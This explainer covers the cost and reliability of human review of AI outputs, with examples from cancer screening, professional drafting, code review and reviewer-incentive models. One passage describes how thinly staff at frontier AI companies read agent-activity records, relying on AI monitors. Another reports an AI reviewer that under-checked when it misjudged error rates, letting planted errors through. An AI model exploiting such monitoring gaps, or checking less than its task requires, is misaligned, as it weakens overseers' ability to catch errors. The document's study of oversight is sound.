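# The oversight tax: the cost of human review of AI outputs, reduced effort in AI-assisted screening, and skill loss

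## Human review of AI outputs and how screening works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change what it does or what results from it. That is roughly the definition in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review an AI system's answers to students. The most familiar form is review, in which a person accepts, corrects or rejects what the system produces. Review takes time. It may also change how carefully the reviewer works and, over the years, how well the reviewer can do the work without the system. Screening for breast and bowel cancer is one of the few fields in which researchers can measure these effects against a known right answer.

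*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduces the mammograms (breast X-rays) of a 71-year-old woman with invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer. A computer system has outlined the tumour and scored how suspicious it looks. A radiologist using the system still has to search the images, and also has to assess the area it outlined. This extra decision takes time, and may lead to needless tests if the outlined tissue is harmless.

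The outline may also affect the search itself, because a radiologist who expects the software to mark tumours may look less thoroughly. This does no harm here but matters a great deal when the software has missed the cancer. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancers. Finally, a radiologist who has read with outlines for years may read less well without them, and so be less able to notice the software's mistakes. These burdens trade off against each other, since a quick check takes less time but lets more of the system's errors through.

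### Oversight tax, safety-net effect and automation bias

"Oversight tax" is a recent, informal phrase with several senses. Vladisav Jovanovic defines the "AI Oversight Tax" as the labour needed to make machine output trustworthy enough to use, including fact-checking, restoring missing context and taking responsibility when the output fails. A companion paper, *When human in the loop fails*, adds that a nominal reviewer is no safeguard once a system runs faster than people can follow and correct it. J. Amelunxen, a German software architect, uses the phrase more narrowly for the load that badly embedded AI puts on its supervisor's attention. According to EIN Presswire's *J. Amelunxen Publishes 'The Oversight Tax,' a Dossier on the Hidden Cost* (2026), organisational research already used the phrase for the burden of over-control and approval bottlenecks, though the press release cites no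 example.

The term "oversight tax" is still unsettled. ClawLab Research's *The Oversight Tax* (2026), a page written by a language model under human supervision, applies it to designers and product owners who validate AI drafts. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that the accounting software company Sage prefers "the verification tax". The term is most useful when it covers the total burden of keeping human reviewers over AI outputs, including checking time, delay, false alarms and maintaining reviewers' skills.

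"Safety-net effect" is an informal name for a person searching less thoroughly because a system is there to catch errors.

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by following a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in a simulated prescribing task. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group that had no software.

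The safety-net effect overlaps with automation bias, but automation bias shows up only when the system is wrong. A radiologist who treats the software as a safety net may search carelessly all day and make no errors if the software makes none. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related state, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of their automation bias.

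### Breast and bowel screening

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most of the literature on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that few researchers have watched people oversee real systems. Cancer screening partly fills this gap, because screening programmes examine very large numbers of people, confirm cancers by biopsy, and learn of many missed cancers later. Researchers can also use these programmes to test for what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either does alone.

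Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, and nearly all of them are healthy. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, takes 0.5% as the typical prevalence of cancer in European programmes that screen every two years. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, assumes about 0.4% for North America. The person who reads a mammogram either calls it normal or recalls the woman for further tests. The most important measures are sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, and the recall rate, the share of women called back.

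In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a safeguard called double reading that long predates AI. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the procedure in Norway, where a consensus or arbitration step usually follows if both readers find something suspicious or if they disagree. In most of the United States, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Recall rates also differ widely between programmes. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected, three American centres recalled 11.8% of women before they introduced AI, against 2.0% in the standard arm of a Swedish trial. Populations and imaging methods differed too, so reading practice explains only part of the gap, but the benefit of an AI system depends on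 what it replaces.

This worked example uses figures from England, which screens women for breast cancer every three years. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) counts 68,664 women referred for further checks in 2023–24. The programme screened about 1.95 million women that year, calculated from the later total of 2.15 million and the 10.3% growth reported in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The recall rate was therefore about 35 per 1,000. The detection rate for 2024/25 was 9.0 per 1,000. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* gives the remaining figures. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

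| Of 1,000 women screened in England | About |
|---|---|
| Recalled for further tests | 35 |
| Recalled, cancer found | 9 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 26 |
| Told that the result is normal | 965 |
| Told normal, interval cancer later | 3 |
| Interval cancer with some sign on the earlier mammogram | 0.6 |
| Interval cancer that most readers would have seen | 0.2 |

About three in four recalls are false alarms. The programme's sensitivity is 9 out of 12, or 75%, if every interval cancer counts as a miss, and about 94% if only those with some sign on the earlier mammogram count. Four in five interval cancers left no sign on that mammogram, so no human or machine reader could have been expected to find them. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* puts interval cancers in England at about 6,000 a year, of which some 1,200 were false negatives, cancers that the earlier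 reading had called normal.

Suppose software also reads the mammograms of the same 1,000 women. It flags 40 mammograms, close to the 4% rate that one Australian study in the review chose, including nine in ten of the 9.6 cancers that have left some sign. (The nine in ten is an assumption for illustration.) The radiologist then has about 31 false flags to dismiss and about one missed cancer to find among the unflagged mammograms. Most of the checking time goes on the false flags, and a radiologist who stopped searching the rest would not notice a problem for a long time.

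The rarity of cancer also makes screening studies hard to run. Sossavi and colleagues calculate that 10,000 screenings at 0.5% prevalence yield about 50 cancers, with a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points. A measured detection rate of 5 per 1,000 could therefore reflect a true rate anywhere from 3.6 to 6.4.

Bowel screening looks for cancer and for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can become cancer. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, watches the video and usually removes suspicious growths during the procedure. Some countries offer colonoscopy as the first screening test, and others offer it only after a stool test has found traces of blood. Adenomas are far more common than breast cancers, and endoscopists often find at least one adenoma in a quarter or more of screening colonoscopies.

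The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. If the endoscopist finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, the ADR is 30%, however many are found in each patient. The ADR is not a sensitivity, because it doesn't show how many patients had adenomas that the endoscopist missed. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected growths on the live video, often with a coloured box. A second radiologist can read a mammogram later, but a colonoscopy ordinarily has one endoscopist, who must steer, search and judge the boxes at the same time.

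### Arrangements for review

In the simplest arrangement, approval, an AI output takes effect only after a person has passed it. Offices that use generative AI often work this way. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe employees who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who spends hours correcting it. Their account draws on testimony from an industry panel, not measurement. MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial of AI in mammography, also used a form of approval. Its radiologists recalled every woman in the top 1% of AI risk scores unless they saw an obvious false positive. Approval fails when it becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* holds that a person who passes every output out of habit is only a step in the process and provides no oversight.

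In concurrent reading, the person does the task with the AI's marks in view and makes the whole decision. CADe works this way, as did two of the mammography studies in the review, where radiologists could call up heat maps and scores during the ordinary reading. Because the person never forms a judgement independent of the marks, reduced effort is hardest for an observer to detect in this arrangement.

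A person can also read first, with the AI as a check. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested two versions in which the AI replaces the second radiologist. In one, the AI's reading counts whenever it agrees with the first radiologist's. In the other, it counts only when neither reading recommends recall. In both versions, the remaining cases go to a second human reader. A milder form is the safety-net alert, which tells a reader who has called an examination normal that the AI flagged it as suspicious.

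A second human who settles disagreements between the radiologist and the AI can prevent many false alarms. In a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues modelled recalling a woman if either the radiologist or the AI found something, with nobody to settle disagreements. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, and the cancer detection rate did not change. The 25.5% is an upper limit from an unusual group of patients.

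Lastly, the AI may determine which cases a person reads, or how many people read each one. Under gatekeeper triage, the software classifies the lowest-risk mammograms as normal and radiologists read the rest. The studies in the review removed 20% to 70% of examinations this way. Some versions also automatically recall the women with the highest scores. MASAI used a more cautious design in which radiologists read every mammogram. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI's marks were visible only for scores of 8 to 10. Triage also changes the mix of cases left for radiologists. Wolfe points out that removing half the cases from a population with 0.4% prevalence raises prevalence among the rest to only 0.8%, but that readers might behave as if it were much higher.

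Under approval, a person checks the software's output for errors. When the person reads first, the software does the checking, and a radiologist who knows that a check will follow has a reason to put in less effort before seeing any AI output. Under gatekeeper triage, nobody looks again at the discarded group, even if it includes a cancer.

Nine of the 13 studies in the review applied AI to old mammograms that radiologists had already read without it. Because AI could not have influenced those readings, such simulations can estimate how many readings a programme would save but cannot detect a safety-net effect.

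### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation makes the people who supervise it worse at their work is much older than AI in radiology. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised it about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

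Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Yet when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. Knowledge of the process also depends on use, since people recall best what they use often and develop such knowledge only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

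Watching is no easier. She wrote, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical difficulty in asking operators to judge whether the computer's decisions are good, when the plant installed it because it decides better than they do. In one study she mentions, performance became worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

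Some of this applies to screening better than the rest. Reading mammograms resembles a vigilance task because the target is rare, but a radiologist works through separate cases and must reach a verdict on each, which is more engaging than watching a dial. Arrangements also differ in how much practice they take away. When the AI adds marks to the screen, the radiologist still reads each image, though perhaps less actively. Gatekeeper triage removes whole examinations, mostly easy ones, and Bainbridge warned that losing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

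The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends Bainbridge's argument to present-day AI and claims that better systems can weaken oversight because they give the overseer less practice. The article does not measure reviewers' skill before and after AI, and its radiologist who drifts into confirming the machine after the hundredth scan is an illustration. Clinical studies are needed to establish whether doctors do lose skill in this way. If they do, the cost will not fall as the software improves. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

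## What checking costs, and how much of it is worth doing

The time spent checking a single AI output is easier to measure than the loss of skill over years that Bainbridge warned about. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives the example of two analysts who each ask an AI system for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The careless analyst saves 28 more minutes, but somebody will later have to deal with the two wrong figures.

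An AI output can take up people's time in six ways. Someone has to specify the task, wait for the result, check it, and repair any errors the check finds. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a sound output causes a needless repair or, in screening, a needless test. An error the reviewer misses takes up time later, often someone else's.

### How long to check

More checking lets fewer errors through, but there must be a point where the errors another minute would catch no longer justify the time. Lijo, an independent researcher, works out where that point is in a preprint written with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. Most of the mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 US Navy report.

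Suppose that a draft contains a serious error with probability q, and that a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The chance of having found it after V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and fifteen finds 95%. Returns diminish because each additional five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors.

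A found error costs R minutes to repair and an escaped one costs c minutes, which is more, so finding an error saves c − R. After V minutes, the probability that the draft still contains an unfound error is q × exp(−V/κ). If the error is there, the reviewer finds it at a rate of 1/κ per minute. The next minute of checking therefore saves, on average,

q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ

minutes. It is worth spending while this is more than one. The reviewer should stop once the probability of an unfound error has fallen to κ/(c − R), and should not check at all if the error rate was below that threshold to begin with. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

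V = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, meaning an error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to drafts of different quality. Its last two columns add up the time for checking, repairs and escaped errors, but not for specifying and waiting.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Cost per draft (minutes) | Cost per draft, unchecked (minutes) |
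|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 | 180 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 | 60 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 8.5 | 11.6 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the AI system's error rate improves from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape as before (fourth column). The reviewer stops checking at the same level of remaining risk in both cases, and reaches it sooner with the better system. Fewer errors escape only once the system's error rate drops below that level, where the reviewer no longer checks at all.

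If better sources or tests made errors easier to find and halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.42% and reviewers would miss half as many errors. Higher stakes also lower the threshold, because a larger c makes each further minute of checking more valuable.

At a 1% error rate, the best check saves less than a tenth of a minute per draft compared with no check. The model leaves out false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly rejected one sound draft in a hundred, and each false alarm wasted ten minutes, the false alarms would waste more time than the check saved.

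A manager can't stop the checks just because a system seems good enough. Someone first has to establish that the error rate is below 0.85%, and Lijo calculates that doing so with 95% confidence takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts, all audited. Those audits must also cover the same kind of task.

### The cost of over-trust

So far the reviewer has known the true error rate. Suppose instead that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that 1% do. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and, finding fewer errors, spends slightly less time on repairs. This saves about 12 minutes per draft. But the number of escaped errors rises from 8.5 to 85 per 1,000 drafts, and at 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

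In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided they still do some checking. Overestimating it by the same factor loses much less. In the same example, believing that the error rate is ten times higher than it is adds 11.5 minutes of checking, but the extra checking catches more errors, so the net loss is only about 7 minutes. An employer who times the work but doesn't audit the results will still see the over-trusting reviewer as more productive.

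These results depend on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one error that matters, a repaired draft is sound, and the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. If reviewers instead stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts with an error that gets past review is no longer constant. It is 0.77% at a 10% error rate and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors get past review when the system is better. The logarithmic rule for checking time failed under the two other detection curves Lijo tried, but the claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse holds for any detection curve.

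The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer counts the full 600 minutes, even though someone else may have to spend them. A reviewer who counted only 60 would set the threshold at 10% and accept anything with a lower error rate unchecked, which is one argument for paying reviewers to stay careful.

Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs against company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of ten hours, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, whereas the theory predicts a gradual increase. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When the model's estimate of the error rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had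 the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when it had the true rate. The low estimate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 to missed errors. This supports the claim about over-trust for one model following written time values. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on human reviewers.

### The break-even cost of an error

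In many workplaces nobody knows κ or c, so Lijo proposes a figure that requires only the time taken and the final error rate, measured with and without the AI system. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even time for correcting an error. If a system saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even time is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The system is then worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to correct.

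In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to do badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo calculates a break-even point of about 47 minutes, meaning the assistance was worthwhile only if someone could discover and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. For comparison, doing the whole task without AI took about 38 minutes.

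The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that little depended on an experimental task. The published data fit both explanations.

An AI system that slows people down can still be worth using if it improves their work and errors are serious enough. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored higher on reasoning. Goh and colleagues didn't report an error rate, so nobody can calculate the break-even figure from the trial. Most studies of AI at work don't audit the finished product in both groups, so the savings they report may come partly from skipped checks.

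### Review time in professional work

*GDPval* (2025) is a widely cited test that compares AI models with human experts on realistic professional tasks. OpenAI announced it with the claim that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the time the model takes to produce a draft. The paper also estimates the gain when an expert reviews each draft and redoes the failures, and Lijo restates the numbers. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

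If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or about 360. The work then goes 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI. If the expert instead asks for new drafts until one is good enough, it goes 1.39 times as fast.

Nobody timed experts working this way. The calculation uses graders' time as the review time and assumes that reviewers never miss an error. It also treats every draft that graders didn't prefer as worthless, though an expert could often repair one. Lijo therefore gives a range, from 1.12 times if every such draft needs a full redo to 3.56 times if repairs take no time.

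Better models will move the speedup up this range but not past its top. If 80% of drafts were good enough and the expert redid the rest from scratch, the speedup would be about 2.1 times. Even with a perfect, instant model, it could not exceed 404/109, or 3.7 times, as long as an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing every draft. To go faster than that, the expert would have to review faster or leave some drafts unreviewed.

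Leaving some drafts unreviewed is sensible if the reviewer knows which ones are risky. Suppose, in Lijo's example, that half of the drafts have a 19% error rate and half have a 1% rate. A reviewer who can't tell them apart spends 12.3 minutes checking each draft. One who can should spend 15.5 minutes on each risky draft and 0.8 on each of the others, which averages 8.2 minutes per draft and misses the same number of errors.

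*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can sort their own work in this way. The team, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would take effect without review. The team set each threshold on half of the cases, aiming for an estimated 81% correct to leave a margin, then tested on the other half whether the arrangement reliably reached 76%.

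GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, so they would be about equal in an ordinary ranking. But to reach the required 81%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If reviewers received answers at random, they would have to read nearly half of either system's answers to reach 81%.

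Accuracy had almost no relation to this sorting ability across the 16 systems. Google's Gemini models sorted badly because their stated confidence was 100% on up to 73% of cases, so it varied too little for a reviewer to use as a warning.

The comparison between systems is more reliable than the percentages. No one reviewed any answers in this study. Instead, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would settle 90% of cases correctly, however hard they were, though they acknowledge that low-confidence cases may be harder than average. If the true figure were 80%, the share of correct answers would fall by about three percentage points with Sonnet 5 and four with GPT-5.4. A target of 76% is also low for medical records. Under their assumption, no arrangement could exceed 90%, because reviewers would get one case in ten wrong.

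### What overseers of AI agents miss

Studies of people are needed to test whether reviewers do settle nine cases in ten. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs code by itself. Without the participants' knowledge, the researchers varied whether the code was correct, contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, or contained a defect that made the checks fail. Every participant experienced all three conditions while the researchers recorded their gaze, heart signals and actions on screen.

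Participants readily found faults when a check had failed, but they often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident while missing them. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had, so the misses were not always due to a lack of effort.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they looked closely only after something had visibly gone wrong. One described checking a system's work at first but stopping once it seemed to be doing well. These interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because there were only 12 and at least half were with students. The experiment is stronger evidence, though its tasks were short and participants who missed a defect lost nothing close to ten hours.

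This is a problem for Lijo's model, in which more time always finds more errors. Suppose that reviewers can't find 30% of errors however long they look. At a 10% error rate, 38.5 errors per 1,000 drafts then escape, made up of 30 that reviewers can't find and the 8.5 that the model already lets through. At a 3% error rate, 17.5 escape (9 plus the same 8.5). A more accurate system would therefore improve the finished work, and longer checks would not make up for a less accurate one. How far the model's most striking result applies depends on the share of errors reviewers can find, which probably varies a great deal between tasks.

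It is also hard to design a display that helps people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence may therefore be a drawback.

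### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of what happens to review inside an organisation. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counts their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague ordinarily reads before they become part of the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI tools and, within a year, to double the number of pull requests completed per person. They had roughly doubled it by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

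Total pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had 310. Based on these percentages, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The number that nobody read rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

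The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These results fit Lijo's account of reviewers who sensibly check less as the code improves, but they also fit overloaded reviewers approving code with faults that nobody has noticed yet. Lijo and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss security problems, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its figures on review are simple trends without a comparison group.

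Review also became slower. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. Automated reviewers add some work too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, 89% of developers said they check whether an AI's comments on a pull request are valid.

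Other software projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active contributors account for it.

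People at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems see only a tiny part of what their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's voluntary reports that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that staff read about 50 of them, or at most about one in a million of all records of agent activity. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the share passed on for review is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These are records of how the agents worked, and staff may still read the resulting code. Even so, this oversight depends almost entirely on whether the monitors flag the right records, just as READY's arrangement depends on a system's confidence in its own answers.

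The effects on reviewers are less well documented. Tate and Yang, who spoke to organisations in New Zealand as well as to their industry panel, report that the author of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer the rest, but with generative AI the reviewer does more than 80%. Those shares alone don't prove that reviewers work more. If a document once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review, and writing now takes 5, the reviewer's share rises to 80% even though reviewing still takes 20 hours.

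However, Tate and Yang describe overloaded reviewers who sometimes let errors go because they can't keep up. Some experts burn out and leave, and their junior replacements are more willing to approve what the AI has written. Tate and Yang don't say how many people or organisations they spoke to, so readers can't judge from their account how often review fails in these ways.

### The limit on reviewers' time

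Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers can properly check every output only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, doesn't exceed the time they have. Otherwise, they must skip some outputs or hurry through all of them.

If reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only 2.6 years. Naito chose such growth rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The paper does cite evidence from patent offices that review time matters. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

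The limit is most serious where anyone can submit work and AI makes it easy to produce, as with patent applications, court filings and scientific papers. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients doesn't rise when software gets faster. The reading workload in cancer screening depends mainly on how many people the programme invites.

A more accurate system may still produce more errors in total if the volume of outputs grows. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 AI outputs a month, of which 4% contain an error. If the volume triples and the error rate halves, errors rise from 40 to 60 a month. The number that reviewers miss also rises by half if they catch the same share as before. With κ = 5 and seven minutes for each output, they catch about 75%, so missed errors rise from 10 to 15. But maintaining seven minutes for each output requires three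 times as many hours of review. If the hours stay the same, each output gets two minutes and twenty seconds, and reviewers catch about 37% of the errors and miss 38.

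## Why reviewers check less as a system improves

Overloaded reviewers check less because they run out of time. Reviewers with plenty of time may also check less once a system seldom makes mistakes. They may decide that checking is no longer worth the effort. They may mean to be careful but lose concentration because they find so few mistakes. Or they may feel that the system, or the company that built it, has taken on part of the responsibility. An employer needs to know which of these is happening, since a bonus might persuade a reviewer who is saving effort to check more, but would do less for one who has lost concentration.

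| Explanation | Checking should fall when | Checking should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of effort | errors become rarer, or matter less to the reviewer | the reviewer gains more by finding an error |
| Lapses of attention | errors become rarer, or a session drags on | errors turn up more often, or the reviewer rests |
| Shared responsibility | someone or something else seems answerable for the result | the reviewer feels personally answerable |

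If reviewers check less after the software improves, they could be saving effort or their attention could be lapsing. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by raising the reward for finding errors while keeping errors equally rare. Reviewers who were saving effort should become careful again, but lapses should at least partly continue. A decline in care during a session would also suggest lapses, because a reviewer who is saving effort has no reason to be more careful in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. If reviewers check less because they share responsibility with the system, checking should drop when the system is introduced, even if it is poor, and need not drop further as it improves.

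### The human-AI contracting paradox

The employer usually bears most of the cost of errors the reviewer misses, so it has to give the reviewer a reason to care about catching them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in 2025 and called their result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the summary in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), an employer who pays for accuracy must pay more and more to keep people checking as the AI becomes more accurate.

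A simplified version shows why. Suppose that checking an output costs the reviewer e in effort, that the AI errs with probability p, and that a check catches an error with probability d. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checks, and so pays a reward R for each result that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right with probability 1 − p. One who checks is right with probability 1 − p + p × d. Checking therefore raises the expected reward by R × p × d, and is worth the effort only if

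R ≥ e / (p × d)

With e = $1 and d = 0.8, the reward must be at least $25 when the AI errs 5% of the time and at least $250 when it errs 0.5% of the time, although the check takes the same work in both cases. The employer also pays the reward on nearly every item, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone checked it.

The cost of preventing an error rises even faster. At a 5% error rate, checking prevents an error in 4% of outputs, so the employer spends about $620 in rewards for each error prevented. At a 0.5% error rate, the employer spends about $62,000. An employer who could see whether reviewers checked, and pay them $1 per check, would spend $25 per prevented error at the 5% rate and $250 at the 0.5% rate.

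Inspecting a random sample of the work doesn't solve this. If the employer inspects one result in ten and pays only for those, each reward has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, fail too, because the payment still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, even if it grows more slowly than 1/p. Their proof covers every scheme that depends only on whether the submitted results are correct, so they propose planting errors for reviewers to find.

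Few employers would multiply pay each time they install better software, so the case where the reward stays the same matters. In an illustrative example from Yin and colleagues, the reviewer chooses what share of errors to catch, and the effort rises with the square of that share. Suppose that catching half of the errors costs the reviewer 12.5 cents of effort per output and catching all of them costs 50 cents. With a fixed reward of $16 per correct result, the reviewer's best choice is as follows.

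| AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 3% | 48% | 15.6 |
| 2% | 32% | 13.6 |
| 1% | 16% | 8.4 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 4.6 |

When the software's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the finished work gets worse. Below about 3% the finished work improves again, but the reviewer then contributes little to it. The exact figures depend on how burdensome checking is assumed to be for the reviewer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reaches the same general conclusion with a formal model in which a person can do worse work with a more accurate algorithm than with a less accurate one.

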